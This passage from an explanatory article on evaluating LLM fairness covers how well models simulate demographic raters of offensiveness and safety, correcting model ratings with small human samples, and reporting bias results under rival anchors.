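If the models had represented the groups accurately, the two columns would match. The models exaggerated how offensive Black raters found the comments and showed a difference for women that barely appears in the real ratings. For Asian raters' views on politeness, their ratings moved in the wrong direction.

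The researchers measured how far probability would have to move along the rating scale to turn a model's predictions into a group's real ratings. For offensiveness, asking a model to answer as a Black rater increased this distance by the equivalent of moving 30% of the probability one more step along the scale. For Black women, the increase was equivalent to moving 35%.

The 11 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, moved closer to every group on average. That suggests instruction training as a possible cause, although the base models also started further from people's ratings. Each text had only about six ratings, so one group's ratings of a text could come from one or two people. The main patterns held up when the researchers checked for this problem.

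Without a profile, the models' ratings were about equally close to those of men and women, but this can differ on another task. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025), five older models judged whether each of 7,958 tweets contained or described sexism. All five agreed more with women than with men, but the closest age group varied by model.

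Telling GPT-4 to answer as a woman raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401 on Krippendorff's alpha, but its agreement with men rose almost as much, from 0.325 to 0.360. The instruction seems to have brought its answers closer to people's in general, not specifically to women's.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the verdicts of their four cultural groups. Only one dataset in that test had verdicts from all four groups, and on it the models didn't consistently do better than a rule that called everything unsafe. They were slightly more useful for choosing which items to send to human raters.

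### Correcting a model with a few human ratings

A better approach is to ask some members of the group and use their ratings to correct the model's. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, do this separately for each group. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected average = model's average on all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) on the texts that people rated

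In an invented example, a model's ratings average 2.6 on 1,000 comments. People over 50 rate a random sample of 50 of these comments. Their ratings of the sample average 2.0, and the model's average 2.7. The corrected average for people over 50 on all 1,000 comments is therefore 2.6 − (2.7 − 2.0) = 1.9.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 offensiveness ratings, using about 200 of them for the correction. They checked how often the confidence interval for an age group contained that group's average in the full data. It did so only 13% of the time when GPT-5.2 answered as a member of the group, 53% when the researchers instead showed it some rated examples, and 95% with the correction. For people over 50, the typical error fell from 28 percentage points when the model answered as a group member to about 5 with the correction. The method helped less on politeness, where the uncorrected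 intervals already contained the group's average about 90% of the time.

Mehrotra and colleagues also tried collecting more ratings from the groups that the model predicted worst. For offensiveness ratings, this reduced the error for people over 50 only from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and the average error across all ages was higher than with random sampling (6.0 against 3.9). These results come from only 20 trials, so small differences may be due to chance. An evaluator can reasonably start with random sampling, as long as each group has enough raters.

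A small sample can also misrepresent the group itself. In those 1,000 ratings, men rated the comments 0.19 points more offensive than women did on a five-point scale. Occhipinti and colleagues used 12,489 ratings from the same collection and found a gap of only about 0.01. An evaluator who used the smaller sample as the standard might fault a model for treating men and women alike.

### Does agreement with the group make a rating right?

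A model could predict perfectly how people over 70 would rate each reply, but those ratings may still be wrong. For example, older people who have taken antihistamines for years might rate the sleeping pill as almost harmless. Their bodies would still clear the drug slowly, so a model that copied their rating would understate the danger.

The raters also may not be the people at risk. One culturally sensitive item that Saakyan and colleagues found is a comment wishing Uganda well in "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries called it harmful, but only one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries did. A model could match the second group's ratings exactly and still fail to account for the danger to gay people.

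This argument has a good reply in the case of offence. A doctor can measure how a drug affects the body, but nobody can measure how offensive an insult is without asking how people take it. If most Muslim readers find a comment about Muslims degrading, it is hard to see what further fact could show that they are mistaken. Mehrotra and colleagues take a similar view of subjective tasks in general, treating disagreement between groups as information to keep, not as error.

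The reply is convincing for offence, provided the raters are the people the text insults. *PluriHarms* reports that people with more experience of toxic content online tended to give higher ratings, which is some evidence against the worry that people who often face abuse might get used to it and give lower ratings. But members of a group still disagree with each other, so the evaluator should report both the average rating and how many members find a text seriously offensive.

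Even a perfect measure of offence wouldn't settle what a developer should do about it. Believers may find criticism of their religion deeply offensive, while others, including members of the same religion, have good reasons to read it. An evaluator who treats the group's view as the standard for offence can still use doctors' ratings for physical danger, and should say which standard applies to which kind of harm.

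### Reporting results without a criterion

Often an evaluator has none of these standards, or only ones that nobody would trust, but several results are still worth reporting. In the second invented case, for example, describing the user as Muslim raised the log odds of a flag by 0.5 on four replies and had no effect on the bicycle reply.

The evaluator can say that the van reply's rating rose by 0.5 more than the bicycle reply's. This holds for any anchor, but it doesn't show which of the two ratings is wrong.

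The report should also give the results under rival anchors. With the bicycle reply as the anchor, the other four replies each have a shift of +0.5. Under the median rule, those four have no shift and the bicycle reply has a shift of −0.5. The evaluator can argue for the bicycle anchor because an unlocked bicycle is equally easy to steal whatever its owner's religion, but should still report both results.

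The general shift, an average rise of 0.4 across the five replies, needs a different approach because some of it may be legitimate. A Muslim user who photographs a station, for instance, might be more likely to face questions from the police. If the expectation table allows an average rise of between 0 and 0.2, the unjustified part is between 0.2 and 0.4. Sampling error widens this range. With a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.55 for the average rise, the unjustified part could be from 0.05 to 0.55.

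The evaluator can also work out what would overturn the conclusion. Here, if the legitimate average rise were 0.25 or more, the ratings would no longer establish any bias. Readers who disagree with the expectation table can then see whether their disagreement would change the conclusion.

A study that flags no items should say that it found no differences between items relative to its anchors. "The model is unbiased" would be a false conclusion in the first invented case, where the model was biased on every item. For the second case, the report could use wording like this:

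Describing the user as Muslim, rather than as having no religion, raised the log odds of a harm flag by an average of 0.4 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.55). The rise was 0.5 on four replies and zero on the fifth, the bicycle reply. We had no outside measure of harm to show how much of the average rise was justified. If the user's religion justifies an average rise of at most 0.2, then at least half of the estimated rise is bias. If it justifies a rise of 0.25 or more, our data do not establish bias. With the bicycle reply as the anchor, the other four replies show differential item functioning (DIF), but under the median rule only the bicycle reply does.
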